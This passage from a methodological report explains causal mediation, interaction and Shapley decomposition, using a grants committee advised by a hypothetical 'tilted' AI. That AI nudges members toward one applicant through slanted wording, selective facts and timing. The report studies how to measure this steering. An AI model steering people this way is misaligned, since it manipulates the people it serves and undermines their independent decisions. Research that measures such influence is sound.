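The foundation can also use the two experiments without assuming that there is no interaction. The *eliminated effect* is the part of the total effect that disappears when the mediator is fixed, calculated as the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. The total effect of 32 points drops by 22, to 10, if the plan never comes up, but by only 2, to 30, if it always does.

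These numbers can help the foundation choose a rule. If it printed the hospital's plan on the first page of everyone's papers, the choice of AI would still make a 30-point difference. Keeping the plan out of every discussion would reduce the difference to 10 points, but the foundation is unlikely to want to hide a relevant fact.

The eliminated effect is less useful for measuring how much of the AI's influence passes through the plan, because it mixes the indirect effect with an interaction:

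eliminated effect = indirect effect + (natural direct effect − controlled direct effect)

The indirect effect here is the 16-point version, with the tilted AI held fixed, and the natural direct effect is also 16 points, with the plan coming up as it would with the neutral AI. The two cases are then

never raised: 22 = 16 + (16 − 10)

always raised: 2 = 16 + (16 − 30)

The term in parentheses is the interaction. The plan comes up in 30 percent of committees even with the neutral AI, and knowing about it makes the AI's direct effect 20 points larger. Keeping the plan out therefore removes another 0.3 × 20 = 6 points that don't come from the tilted AI making the plan come up more often. Raising the plan in every committee instead adds 0.7 × 20 = 14 points, because it strengthens the AI's direct effect in the 70 percent of committees that would not have heard about the plan with the neutral AI.

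The experiments provide the 22 and the 2 but can't separate either number into its two parts without further assumptions. A small eliminated effect therefore doesn't show that the plan is unimportant. Here, the indirect effect is 16 points, but an interaction cancels all but 2 of them.

Estimating an eliminated effect takes about as many committees as estimating a two-way interaction. With four groups of equal size, the estimate's standard error is 2/√N, so detecting an effect of 22 percentage points with 80 percent power takes about 650 committees. If some members don't read or believe the information meant to hold the fact constant, the estimate will usually be too small.

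### Letting each committee meet twice

The *crossover design* shows what the same committee does with both versions of the AI, which the parallel design can't. Each committee meets twice. Suppose 100 committees first meet with the neutral AI, and the plan comes up in 30 of them. All 100 then meet again with the tilted AI, and the experimenter makes the plan come up in the same 30 and keeps it out of the other 70. Their second decisions give the average of Y(1, M(0)), an outcome that can't be observed for any group in an ordinary experiment.

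If 52 of them choose A, the indirect effect with the tilted AI held fixed is 68 − 52 = 16 percentage points. The 68 is the number that choose A among another 100 committees, which use the tilted AI in their first meeting. These committees use the neutral AI in their second meeting, which is used to estimate the indirect effect with the neutral AI held fixed.

This design allows interactions, but it still assumes that the manipulation has no side effects and that there is no carry-over from the first meeting to the second decision. A committee that chose B on Monday may stick to B on Friday just to be consistent. Remembering the plan is less of a problem, because the committees that heard about it at the first meeting are supposed to hear about it again.

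If these assumptions fail, the second meetings don't narrow the bounds. The experimenter can partly test for carry-over by leaving the plan unchanged in some of the second meetings. If there is no carry-over, those committees should choose A about as often as committees that had the same AI in their first meeting.

One way to avoid carry-over is to use different people the second time. Imai and colleagues suggest this for studies of hiring discrimination, which send employers résumés with either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. Researchers would collect real résumés from African American applicants, then send the originals to some employers and copies with white-sounding names to others. The applicants' qualifications stay the same, and no employer sees the same résumé twice.

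This doesn't work as well for committees. A résumé can go to a different employer, but whether the plan comes up depends on the same members who make the decision. If the experimenter copied the pattern from 100 neutral-AI committees onto 100 others, the plan would come up in a random 30 of them rather than in the 30 where the members would have raised it. The experiment would then measure the effect of distributing the fact at random, which Imai and colleagues distinguish from the natural indirect effect. In the earlier example with careful readers, this method would put Y(1, M(0)) at 25 percent when the true figure is 50.

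### Encouraging the fact to come up

Some mediators, such as anxiety, are hard to set to a chosen value. In the *parallel encouragement design*, the first experiment stays the same, but the second randomizes a nudge as well as the AI. Some committees get a nudge to bring up the plan, perhaps a link to the county's health news. Others get a reminder to stick to the two applications, and the rest get neither.

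Researchers can then calculate bounds on the indirect effect, both for all committees and for those in which the nudge changes whether the plan comes up. This assumes that the nudge affects the decision only through the plan and never has the opposite of its intended effect. Both assumptions can fail. For the experiment on immigration news, Imai and colleagues suggest making people anxious by having them write about a frightening event in their lives. Some may take the task as a hint that the study is about the negative side of immigration, and others may feel calmer after writing.

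Imai and colleagues compared the designs using the population they had simulated for that experiment. With the treatment story held fixed, the true indirect effect was 30.1 points overall and 39.2 points among the people whose anxiety the nudge could change.

| Design | Bounds on the indirect effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Only the story randomized | −17.5 to 82.5 |
| Parallel | 9.0 to 69.3 |
| Parallel encouragement | 2.6 to 71.8 |
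| Parallel encouragement, only people the nudge can change | 8.9 to 68.6 |

The added experiments show that the effect is positive, but its size remains very uncertain. When the other stories were held fixed, the true effect was close to zero, and none of the designs could establish its sign.

In a *crossover encouragement design*, each committee meets again with the other AI, and a random half get a nudge to repeat what happened with the plan the first time. This gives an estimate instead of bounds, but only for committees where the nudge works, and it again requires that nothing carry over from the first meeting to the second.

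### Adding and removing parts of the treatment

Researchers can also use *implicit mediation analysis*, in which they add or remove features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others, without measuring or setting any mediator. Bullock and Green recommend this approach in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (2021). Keele (2014) gives the example of three groups that receive no money, money without conditions, or money with conditions. The difference in outcomes between the last two groups is the effect of adding the conditions.

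Randomization justifies that comparison, but it doesn't show why the conditions matter. If families must send their children to school to get the money, the requirement could work by increasing attendance or by signaling that the government values education.

Adding components in a fixed order also leaves some combinations untested. *Mechanisms*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes an experiment in which households received tips for saving water, tips plus an appeal, or tips plus an appeal and a comparison to their peers. Adding the comparison made the savings last longer, but the experiment can't show whether the comparison would have worked by itself. Testing that would require a full factorial design.

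Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 US participants to one of three activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. In 128 groups, each member spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. In 132 groups, members answered similar questions in writing without an AI. In the other 131, they watched an unrelated video.

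A language model then rated the discussions on measures such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. AI-guided reflection improved the ratings by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with unassisted reflection. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The improvement came from groups with opposing views, with no clear gain in groups whose members started on the same side.

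Unassisted reflection had no detectable benefit, so the AI conversation seems to have added something beyond time to think. But the estimates imply an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations for unassisted reflection, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so a useful effect is still possible. The AI condition also differed from the writing condition in that the AI could ask follow-up questions and its users had just practiced chatting. A fourth condition with an AI conversation about something unrelated would help separate these explanations. The same model guided the reflection and rated the discussions, so its ratings might favor arguments it had helped people develop, though Li and colleagues did check them against another model and human judgments.

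Better discussions did not lead to larger changes of opinion. On a seven-point scale, participants moved by an average of 0.73 points over the whole session in the AI condition, 0.76 with unassisted reflection and 0.79 with the video. The AI did make participants move earlier. Its users had shifted by 0.42 points before the discussion, compared with 0.24 in the video group, but the video group then shifted more during the discussion. A researcher who measured opinions only before the discussion would have wrongly concluded that the AI changed them more than the video did.

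In the other experiment, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues isolated the effect of talking to other people (*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, 2023). They recruited constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform and analyzed data from 402 of them. Some joined a moderated online group discussion, others went through the same material and tradeoffs alone, and a control group had access to the information but could skip it.

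The outcome was an average over 41 survey questions about satisfaction, knowledge, emotions, trust and similar topics, each scaled from 0 to 100 percent. Compared with the control group, individual deliberation raised this average by 3.3 percentage points and public discussion raised it by 5.8. The 2.5-point difference is the estimated benefit of discussion over deliberating alone (p = 0.006). This benefit did not extend to knowledge, which rose by 7 points with individual deliberation and 4 with discussion, although that difference was not statistically significant.

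The 3.3 points can't be attributed solely to thinking, or the 2.5 solely to talking, because the conditions also differed in other ways. The people who deliberated alone had to go through material that the control group could skip, so the 3.3 points also include the effect of seeing more information. The discussion had a moderator and lasted 45 to 60 minutes, while the other two conditions took 10 to 20.

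It also required people to show up at a set time, so those who attended may have differed from people in the other conditions. Minozzi and colleagues weighted the data to balance characteristics such as age, education and political interest, but weighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure. An experiment with an AI has the same problem if one condition makes more members leave before the vote than another.

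Neither experiment measured a group decision. For the grants committee, both suggest keeping the task, its length and the participants the same in every condition and changing only what the AI contributes.

### Treatments that come apart

The statisticians James Robins and Thomas Richardson developed a more formal version of this idea in 2010. It splits a treatment into meaningful components that affect the outcome through different pathways (*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, 2026). The effects of these components are called *separable effects*.

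Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, illustrate them with cigarettes. Suppose a trial has compared smoking with quitting, and researchers want to know how much of the effect on heart attacks passes through high blood pressure. Let N be exposure to nicotine and O exposure to everything else in a cigarette. Smokers have N = O = 1, and people who quit have N = O = 0. A nicotine-free cigarette would give a new combination, N = 0 and O = 1.

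If nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in a cigarette affects blood pressure, people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would have the blood pressure of nonsmokers and all the other effects of smoking. Their outcome would equal Y(1, M(0)). If no other factor affects both blood pressure and heart attacks, researchers can use the usual mediation formula to predict this outcome from the original trial, and they can test the prediction in a new trial once nicotine-free cigarettes are available.

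*Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) applies this approach to a real trial, estimating a direct effect of estrogen therapy on deaths from prostate cancer. But some treatments don't split into a part that acts through the mediator and a part that doesn't. Andrews and Didelez consider knee surgery, with walking speed as the mediator. The quality of the artificial knee and the skill of the surgeon are separate components, but both probably affect walking speed, so changing one does not isolate the effect that passes through walking speed.

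### Hybrid messages

An AI's first message is easier to take apart than a cigarette. The case for the following design rests on reasoning, not on an experiment with groups. It goes beyond the factorial design by letting the AI write a new message for each committee:

1. The neutral and tilted versions of the AI read the same applications and the same chat. Each drafts a message, but the system does not post either one.
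2. A language model lists the facts in each draft.
3. The model writes four messages, one for each combination of the two sets of facts and the two styles of wording.
4. Coders check the messages, and a computer randomly chooses one to post at a fixed time.

Two of the four messages are hybrids. One has the tilted AI's facts in neutral wording, and the other has the neutral AI's facts in tilted wording.

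If the mediator is the set of facts in the message, the committee's response to the second hybrid is a direct observation of Y(1, M(0)). This is possible because the unsent draft shows which facts the neutral AI would have chosen, without the committee being exposed to that AI.

If the results matched the rows of the factorial table where the AI posts late, switching from neutral to tilted facts would add 10 points with neutral wording and 18 with tilted wording. Both effects are differences between randomized groups, so the analyst can estimate them without assuming sequential ignorability or no interaction.

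If the model rewrote only the hybrids, they might sound less natural than the originals, so it should rewrite all four messages. The experimenter could also post some original drafts to check that rewriting does not change the decision. One draft may also include a fact that the other leaves out. If only the tilted AI mentions the clinic's overrun, the model has to guess how the neutral AI would have described it.

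### After the group replies

The design works only for the first message. Suppose a committee receives the hybrid with neutral facts and tilted wording, and a member replies, "So is the clinic even needed?" The experimenter can ask the neutral AI to draft a second message, but that message will respond to a question that the tilted wording provoked. The experimenter would need replies to the neutral AI's own first message to find out which facts it would have chosen next, but the committee never received that message. A language model could write those replies, but the result would then depend on simulated members.

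The reply is a confounder affected by the treatment. It influences which facts the AI mentions next, and it can affect the vote directly, for instance if the question makes other members doubt the clinic. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) concludes that separable effects can't be interpreted as mediation when such a confounder is present.

Suppose tilted wording directly adds 4 points to A's share. It also raises the chance that a member asks about the need for a clinic from 20 to 50 percent, and whenever someone asks, the AI mentions the hospital's plan, which adds 20 points. The wording then adds another 0.3 × 20 = 6 points on average by changing which facts come up. An experiment would measure an effect of 4 points if it ended after the first message, but 10 if it let the conversation continue.

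The second experiment is still worth running. The experimenter can give the AI separate instructions for wording and for choosing facts, randomize both, and let it respond to whatever members write. According to *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026), separable effects remain well defined despite such confounding, as long as the interventions on the components are well defined. The 10 points are then the effect of the wording instruction, including the effect of any facts it leads members to ask for. The foundation needs this number if it plans to change the instruction, but it is larger than the effect of the framing channel, which is defined with the facts held fixed.

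## Whether channel shares survive when the channels interact

Suppose the foundation runs the factorial experiment with so many committees that it knows all eight percentages exactly. Tilting the wording, the facts and the timing together raises A's share from 40 to 76 percent, and the foundation wants to know how much of this 36-point rise came from the wording. The eight percentages support several answers, and more data won't narrow them down, because the percentages already contain everything the experiment can reveal about average effects.

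### Adding channels and removing them

Tilting one channel of the neutral AI at a time adds only 16 points in total (4 for wording, 10 for facts and 2 for timing), which leaves 20 of the 36 points unexplained. Making one channel of the fully tilted AI neutral at a time removes 62 points in total (20 for wording, 28 for facts and 14 for timing), which is 26 more than the 36 to be explained.

The interactions account for both discrepancies. Measured from the neutral AI, framing and selection together add 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Selection and timing add 4 extra points, framing and timing add 2, and the combination of all three adds another 6. Adding each channel alone misses these 20 points. Removing each channel alone counts every two-way interaction twice, because it disappears when either channel is removed, and the three-way interaction three times. The total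 is therefore 16 + 2 × 14 + 3 × 6 = 62 points.

The contributions do sum to 36 if the foundation tilts the channels in sequence and leaves each one tilted. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on explaining why two runs of a bank's forecasting model differ, points out that every order gives an exact split, but that the order decides which input gets the interactions. With three channels there are six orders:

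| Order of tilting | Framing | Selection | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| framing, selection, timing | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| framing, timing, selection | 4 | 28 | 4 |
| selection, framing, timing | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| selection, timing, framing | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| timing, framing, selection | 6 | 28 | 2 |
| timing, selection, framing | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Framing's share of the total shift ranges from 11 percent (4 of 36 points) to 56 percent (20 of 36), depending on the order in which the channels are counted. The claim that half the shift came from framing is roughly right in two of the six orders and badly wrong in three.

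Medical researchers face the same problem. The LEADER trial randomly assigned 9,340 patients with type 2 diabetes to the drug liraglutide or a placebo. Some patients died after a major cardiovascular event, some after damage to small blood vessels, and others after both or neither. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, estimated how deaths would change if one step along these paths happened at the rate seen with liraglutide and the others at the rates seen with the placebo. Switching the rate of first cardiovascular events lowered deaths, while switching the death rates had no detectable effect. But the effect of switching one step generally depends on which rates the other steps have, and the effects along separate paths may not add up to the total effect.

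### Averaging over the orders

Deng and colleagues also offer a version in which the shares add up to the total effect, based on a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. A channel's *Shapley value* is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the channels. In the table above, framing gets (4 + 4 + 12 + 20 + 6 + 20) / 6 = 11 points, selection gets 18 and timing gets 7, for a total of 36.

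The same numbers come from splitting each interaction equally among the channels involved. Framing gets its own 4 points, half of the 8 it shares with selection, half of the 2 it shares with timing, and a third of the 6 that need all three:

4 + 8/2 + 2/2 + 6/3 = 11

The result is also the same whether the foundation starts from the neutral AI or the tilted one, which is an advantage over the simpler methods.

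The equal split is a convention, though. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) justifies averaging over the orders because, in theory, none deserves preference. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) quotes Shapley as calling his value an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". If the foundation knows something about how the channels are organized, it may want a split that takes this into account.

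For example, an AI can slant a fact only if it has chosen to mention it, so someone could argue that selection always comes before framing. Averaging over the three orders that put selection before framing gives framing 17.3 points, selection 11.3 and timing 7.3. Framing's share rises from 31 to 48 percent and overtakes selection's, even though the committees and votes are the same. The argument for this order isn't conclusive, since members read the facts and the wording together in a finished message, but the data don't rule it out.

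A Shapley division is useful when a fixed total has to be shared. If three suppliers provided the AI's fact search, writing style and schedule, and had to split a $36,000 penalty for the tilt, shares of $18,000, $11,000 and $7,000 respectively would be defensible.

The Shapley values are much less useful to a designer who wants to remove one channel. Making the tilted AI's wording neutral lowers A's share by 20 points, not the 11 implied by the Shapley value for wording. If the designer has already corrected the facts and the timing, the same change lowers it by only 4 points. The Shapley values also imply that correcting the facts would lower A's share by 18 points, the same as correcting both the wording and the timing (11 + 7). The actual reductions are 28 points for the facts and 26 for the wording and timing together.

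The method can be more misleading when researchers apply it to records of ordinary meetings, where the channels tend to vary together. Suppose only wording affects votes, but early messages tend to be the slanted ones, so that timing and wording have a correlation of 0.8. Timing alone then predicts 0.8² = 64 percent of the variation in votes that wording predicts. Timing gets credit for that 64 percent if it comes first in the order and for nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley share is the average, 32 percent, even though changing the timing would not change any votes. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) warns of this problem. The factorial experiment avoids it by randomizing each channel independently.

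Another option is to report the interactions separately instead of dividing them among the channels. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) presents the economist Martin Biewen's argument for this, which uses the example of instant coffee. A cup takes both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added second. For the committees, this means reporting 4, 10 and 2 points for the separate channels and 20 for their interactions.

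That report doesn't depend on an order, but it does depend on the starting point. Measured from the tilted AI, the separate effects are 20, 28 and 14 points, and the interactions come to −26. Both reports describe the same eight percentages. The first suits a foundation that has a neutral AI and worries that it could become tilted, and the second suits one that already has the tilted AI.

### Four parts instead of two

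In the mediation example, the hospital's plan accounted for either 25 or 50 percent of a 32-point effect, depending on which AI the analyst held fixed. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele developed a *four-way decomposition* that shows where the difference comes from. It treats interaction and mediation as separate questions.

The calculation starts with a reference value for the mediator, here that the plan does not come up. The tilted AI adds 10 points without the plan (from 30 to 40 percent) and 30 points with it (from 50 to 80), so the interaction is 20 points. The plan comes up in 30 percent of committees with the neutral AI and 70 percent with the tilted one. The four parts are:

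| Part of the effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 40 − 30 | 10 |
| Interaction only | 20 × 0.30 | 6 |
| Mediation and interaction | 20 × (0.70 − 0.30) | 8 |
| Mediation only | (50 − 30) × (0.70 − 0.30) | 8 |

The first part is the controlled direct effect without the plan, meaning the effect the tilted AI would have if the plan were kept from coming up. The second arises in committees where the plan would come up even with the neutral AI, and where its coming up makes the tilted AI more effective. The third, the *mediated interaction*, arises only if the tilted AI changes whether the plan comes up and also has a different effect once it does. The fourth is the effect that the change in how often the plan comes up would have if the AI were otherwise neutral.

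The earlier 16-point indirect effect is the sum of the mediation-only part and the mediated interaction, while the 8-point version is just the mediation-only part. The answers of 50 and 25 percent therefore differ only in whether the 8 points of mediated interaction are included in the indirect effect. Reporting the four parts separately avoids this choice, but each part has its intended causal meaning only if the assumptions of mediation analysis hold, including the untestable cross-world condition.

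The four parts also depend on a convention, because the first two change with the reference value the analyst chooses. If the reference is "the plan always comes up", the direct part is 80 − 50 = 30 points and the interaction-only part is −14, while the other two stay at 8 points each. As percentages of the total, the direct part goes from 31 to 94 and the interaction-only part from 19 to −44, a negative share that is arithmetically correct but hard to interpret.

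### Two mediators that affect each other

The number of parts grows quickly when a second mediator is added. Suppose again that tilted wording leads some members to ask whether the clinic is needed, and that this question makes the hospital's plan more likely to come up. The question and the plan are then linked mediators.

Gao, Li and Luo (2020), in *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators*, extended the four-way decomposition to such cases. They split the total effect into ten parts for unlinked mediators but nine for linked ones, because they could not separate two of the interactions when the mediators were linked. The journal version (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) defines those two interactions differently, which gives ten parts in both cases: a direct effect, three interactions without mediation, four mediated interactions and two indirect effects.

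The data can't isolate the effect that runs from the AI through the question to the plan and then to the vote. An analyst would have to know what a committee would do if a member's question affected whether the plan came up, but everything else happened as if no one had asked it. Gao and colleagues therefore count this path as part of the effect through the first mediator, the question. The part they assign to the second mediator, the plan, covers only cases where the AI makes the plan come up other than through the question. That part can be much smaller than the effect of keeping the plan out of the discussion.

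They applied the method to survey data on 8,920 Americans, with heavy drinking as the treatment and systolic blood pressure as the outcome. The mediators were body mass index and GGT, a liver enzyme that rises with both drinking and obesity. For men of average age, heavy drinking was associated with systolic pressure 1.93 mmHg higher. Of this difference, 1.10 mmHg was direct, 0.21 went through body mass index and 0.40 through GGT. The seven interactions made up the remaining 0.22, and the 95 percent interval for each included zero.

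If nearly 9,000 people are too few to estimate any of the seven interactions precisely, a few hundred committees are probably too few as well, unless the interactions are much larger. The causal interpretation is also uncertain, because nobody randomized drinking and the analysis adjusted only for age and sex. Heavy drinkers may also differ in smoking, diet and many other things that affect blood pressure.

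### The same channels on another scale

Two channels can add up exactly in log-odds and still interact in percentage points, as in the earlier example that started from 50 percent. The direction of the interaction can even depend on where the committees start. Suppose two channels each triple the odds of choosing A. From 50 percent, either channel alone raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and both together raise them to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Each channel adds 25 points alone, but the two together add only 40, so they appear to weaken each other.

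Now suppose the committees start strongly in favor of the clinic, with only 10 percent choosing A. Tripling the odds once raises this to 25 percent, and tripling them again raises it to 50. Each channel adds 15 points alone and the two together add 40, so now they appear to reinforce each other, even though each channel triples the odds in both cases.

Percentage points are the better scale for the foundation because they show how many grants would go to a different applicant. But the foundation can't assume that an interaction measured in evenly divided committees will be the same in committees that start out leaning one way.

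Shares can depend less on the scale than interactions do. In the eight-cell table, the Shapley shares for framing, selection and timing are 31, 50 and 19 percent when measured in points, and 31, 49 and 20 percent in log-odds. In this case, the rule for dividing the interactions affects the shares far more than the scale does.

### How framing changes with what the reader knows

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, from November 2026, provides data on how wording and information interact. In each scenario a model chose between a safe option and a gamble. In one scenario, which closely resembles the standard disease problem, the safe option saves 200 of 600 people, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The researchers described the outcomes either as gains ("200 people are saved") or as losses ("400 people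 will die"). They also let the model read at most 0, 2, 3 or 4 of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered matters such as cost, reliability and the worst case.

The six models made 11,519 choices in all. The table shows how many percentage points more often they chose the safe option with gain wording than with loss wording:

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
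| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The six gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points with no cards, and all were smaller with two cards. The gap grew again between two and four cards for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

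A share can mean little when two influences can replace each other. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the safe option 38 percent of the time with loss wording and no cards, and 100 percent of the time with gain wording and four cards. Changing the wording first accounts for the whole 62-point difference. Adding the cards first raises safe choices to 96 percent, which leaves only 4 points for the wording. Wording's share is therefore 100 percent in one order and about 7 percent in the other. The Shapley division gives it 53 percent, which doesn't match the effect of wording either with or without the cards.

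Whether the cards weakened the framing effect for Gemini depends on the scale. Over all versions of the scenarios, including paraphrases, its gap fell from 30 percentage points with no cards to 8 with four. But the loss wording cut the odds of a safe choice to roughly an eighth in both conditions (a log odds ratio of −2.1). With four cards Gemini nearly always chose the safe option, which left little room for a gap in percentage points. The log odds ratio with four cards is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −3.4 to −0.7, so the framing effect may still have changed on that scale.

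The study doesn't prove that information weakens framing, even in these models. Models with no cards answered in one step, while models with cards first chose which to read, so the prompt format may explain part of the drop in the framing effect from no cards to two. The cards also mostly gave reasons against the gamble. A model that leaned toward gambling under loss wording may have switched because of those reasons and still been just as sensitive to wording. Many runs also exposed the model to both wordings, because the card on benefits described what would be saved and the card on the worst case described what would be lost.

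When the limit rose from two cards to four, the gap shrank by 7 to 12.5 points in four models and grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini. The format was the same for two, three and four cards, so it can't explain these changes. Reasons against gambling can't explain the growth either, because Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini gambled more often under loss wording when they could read more cards. But the models chose their own cards, so a higher limit changed which cards they read as well as how many.

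For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the "400 people will die" version of the disease scenario. The models may have seen the standard version of this problem in training. All six models are old by current standards, and they answered without a reasoning step.

The comparison with 198 students is weaker still. Each topic appeared with only one wording, and the gain scenarios always came first. Students chose how many cards to open. They opened all four in 54 percent of the gain decisions but only 34 percent of the loss decisions, perhaps because they were getting tired. When students opened at most one card, the gap was 19 points, but this could reflect the topic, the order or the kind of student who opens few cards. When they opened all four, the gap was 6 points, with an interval from −6 to 17, so there could still be a sizable framing effect.

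A framing effect measured among people who have read only the AI's message may be very different among grants committee members who have read both applications. So the foundation should measure the effect using the papers its members actually get.

### Claims that keep their meaning

Each of the eight percentages in the factorial table is the share of committees that choose A with a particular version of the AI, and this meaning doesn't depend on how strongly the channels interact. The differences between the percentages are also well defined, as long as the settings are stated. For example, another experiment could test the claim that, with one-sided facts and early timing, neutral wording would lower A's share from 76 to 56 percent.

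The same is true of removing several channels at once. Making both the wording and the facts neutral lowers A's share by 34 points, from 76 to 42 percent. A designer has to read this drop from the table, because adding the two separate reductions would give 48 points. The eliminated effect for the hospital's plan is just as definite, provided the foundation states whether the plan always comes up or never does.

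The statement "31 percent of the shift came from framing" has no definite meaning unless the author also gives the comparison, the scale and the rule for dividing the interactions among the channels. Most readers would take it to mean that neutral wording would remove 31 percent of the shift, but switching the fully tilted AI to neutral wording would remove 56 percent. If some channels push toward A and others toward B, the total shift can be close to zero, so a single channel's share can exceed 1,000 percent.

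Giving a channel a single share is reasonable when the interactions are small. Researchers can check this by reporting the channel's smallest and largest contributions across all the orders. If framing accounted for 30 to 34 percent depending on the order, "about a third" would be a fair summary, but no single figure would fairly summarize a range of 11 to 56 percent.

Even if everyone agreed on the rule, chance error would give the Shapley share of 31 percent a 95 percent interval of roughly 14 to 47 percent with 710 committees. Detecting the 20-point drop from neutral wording with 80 percent power would take about 780 committees in the full factorial design. A foundation interested only in that drop could compare only the two versions of the AI involved, which would take about 200 committees.

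## From members' opinions to the group's decision

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far measured individuals' opinions, but the foundation wants to know which program its committee will fund. The foundation can't apply the results directly, because a committee's vote does not change in proportion to its members' opinions.

### Five independent votes

Suppose each of the five members votes for A with probability p, independently of the others. A wins if it gets at least three votes, which has the probability

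10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five votes for A. Suppose also that framing and selection each raise every member's support by 10 percentage points, and that both together raise it by 20. For the members, the two channels add up exactly. The committee's chance of choosing A behaves differently:

| Members' support without a tilt | No channel tilted | One channel tilted | Both tilted |
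|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 68.3% | 83.7% |

When support starts at 30 percent, one channel adds 15.4 points and both add 33.7, which is more than twice as much. When it starts at 50 percent, one channel adds 18.3 points and both add 33.7, which is less than twice as much. The channels' effects add up for the committee as well only when support starts at 40 percent.

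This happens because a member's vote changes the outcome only if the other four split two against two. The chance of that split is 37.5 percent when support is 50 percent, but less than 5 percent when support is 10 percent. One more point of support from every member therefore adds about 1.9 points to A's chance in an evenly divided committee and only 0.24 points in one that strongly favors the clinic.

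The voting rule also affects how the channels combine. If A needed all five votes, its chance of winning would rise from 3.1 percent at 50 percent support to 7.8 percent with one channel and 16.8 percent with both. The joint effect would then be larger than the sum of the separate effects, whereas under majority rule it is smaller from the same starting point.

An interaction would appear here in a count of committee decisions but not in a survey of the members. Both results would be correct, as they can be when one analysis uses percentage points and another uses log-odds, so researchers who estimate a channel's effect have to state whether they mean its effect on members or on committees.

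Majority rule alone doesn't explain the interactions in the factorial table, though. With late messages, tilted wording raised A's share of committee decisions by 4 points when the facts were balanced and by 12 when they were one-sided. If members voted independently, their support for A would have to rise by about 2.2 and 6.5 points to produce those results, so the wording would still have about three times as much effect on members when the facts were one-sided.

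Real members rarely vote independently after a discussion. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, the median round without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. If all five members always voted alike, the committee's chance of choosing A would equal each member's, and two channels that each raised a member's chance by 10 points would together raise the committee's by exactly 20.

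The effect also depends on which members change their minds. Suppose two members are certain to vote for A, two are certain to vote for B, and the fifth is equally likely to vote for either. If the AI makes the fifth member certain to vote for A, average support for A rises by 10 points and A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 100 percent. If it instead raises one B supporter's chance of voting for A from 0 to 50 percent, average support also rises by 10 points, but A's chance of winning rises only to 75 percent.

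### How discussion mixes the channels

Suppose the AI messages members privately, like one of the facilitators Córdova and colleagues tested. In minute 2, it tells one member in neutral terms that the clinic went over budget on an earlier grant. In minute 12, after two colleagues have backed the clinic, that member writes, "The dentists can't handle money."

The AI influenced her through its selection of facts, since she would not have considered the overrun without it. Her colleagues get the same fact in slanted words, two of them after taking a position. An analyst who looked only at what the colleagues read would find framing and timing effects, even though the AI's own message was neutral and early.

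The colleagues' share of the effect can be large. Suppose the AI's message raises the first member's support for A by 10 points, and there is a 60 percent chance that she passes it on. Her slanted version raises each colleague's support by 15 points, while the AI's neutral sentence would have raised it by 5. Average support then rises by

(10 + 4 × 0.6 × 15) / 5 = 9.2 points

If she had repeated the AI's sentence word for word, the rise would have been 4.4 points, so more than half of the effect comes from how she retold the fact. In an experiment that randomizes the AI's choice of facts, all 9.2 points would count as the effect of selection. The foundation needs that total to decide whether the AI should mention the overrun, but the effect might be much smaller in a committee with more careful speakers.

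There is some evidence that groups pick up what an AI mentions. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams talked about an object more just after the AI had mentioned it than at other times. But the AI may have mentioned objects that were about to become relevant, so this comparison alone does not show how much the teams would have talked about them anyway.

### What randomizing whole committees can estimate

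Randomizing whole committees gives valid estimates of the total effect, the main effects, the interactions, and the effect of a rule such as printing the hospital's plan in everyone's papers, however much the members influence one another. Each estimate includes whatever the discussion adds.

Researchers can also estimate effects on summaries of the members' opinions. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, define two useful ones for attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1:

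homogenization = spread before − spread after

polarization = (average after − average before) × side

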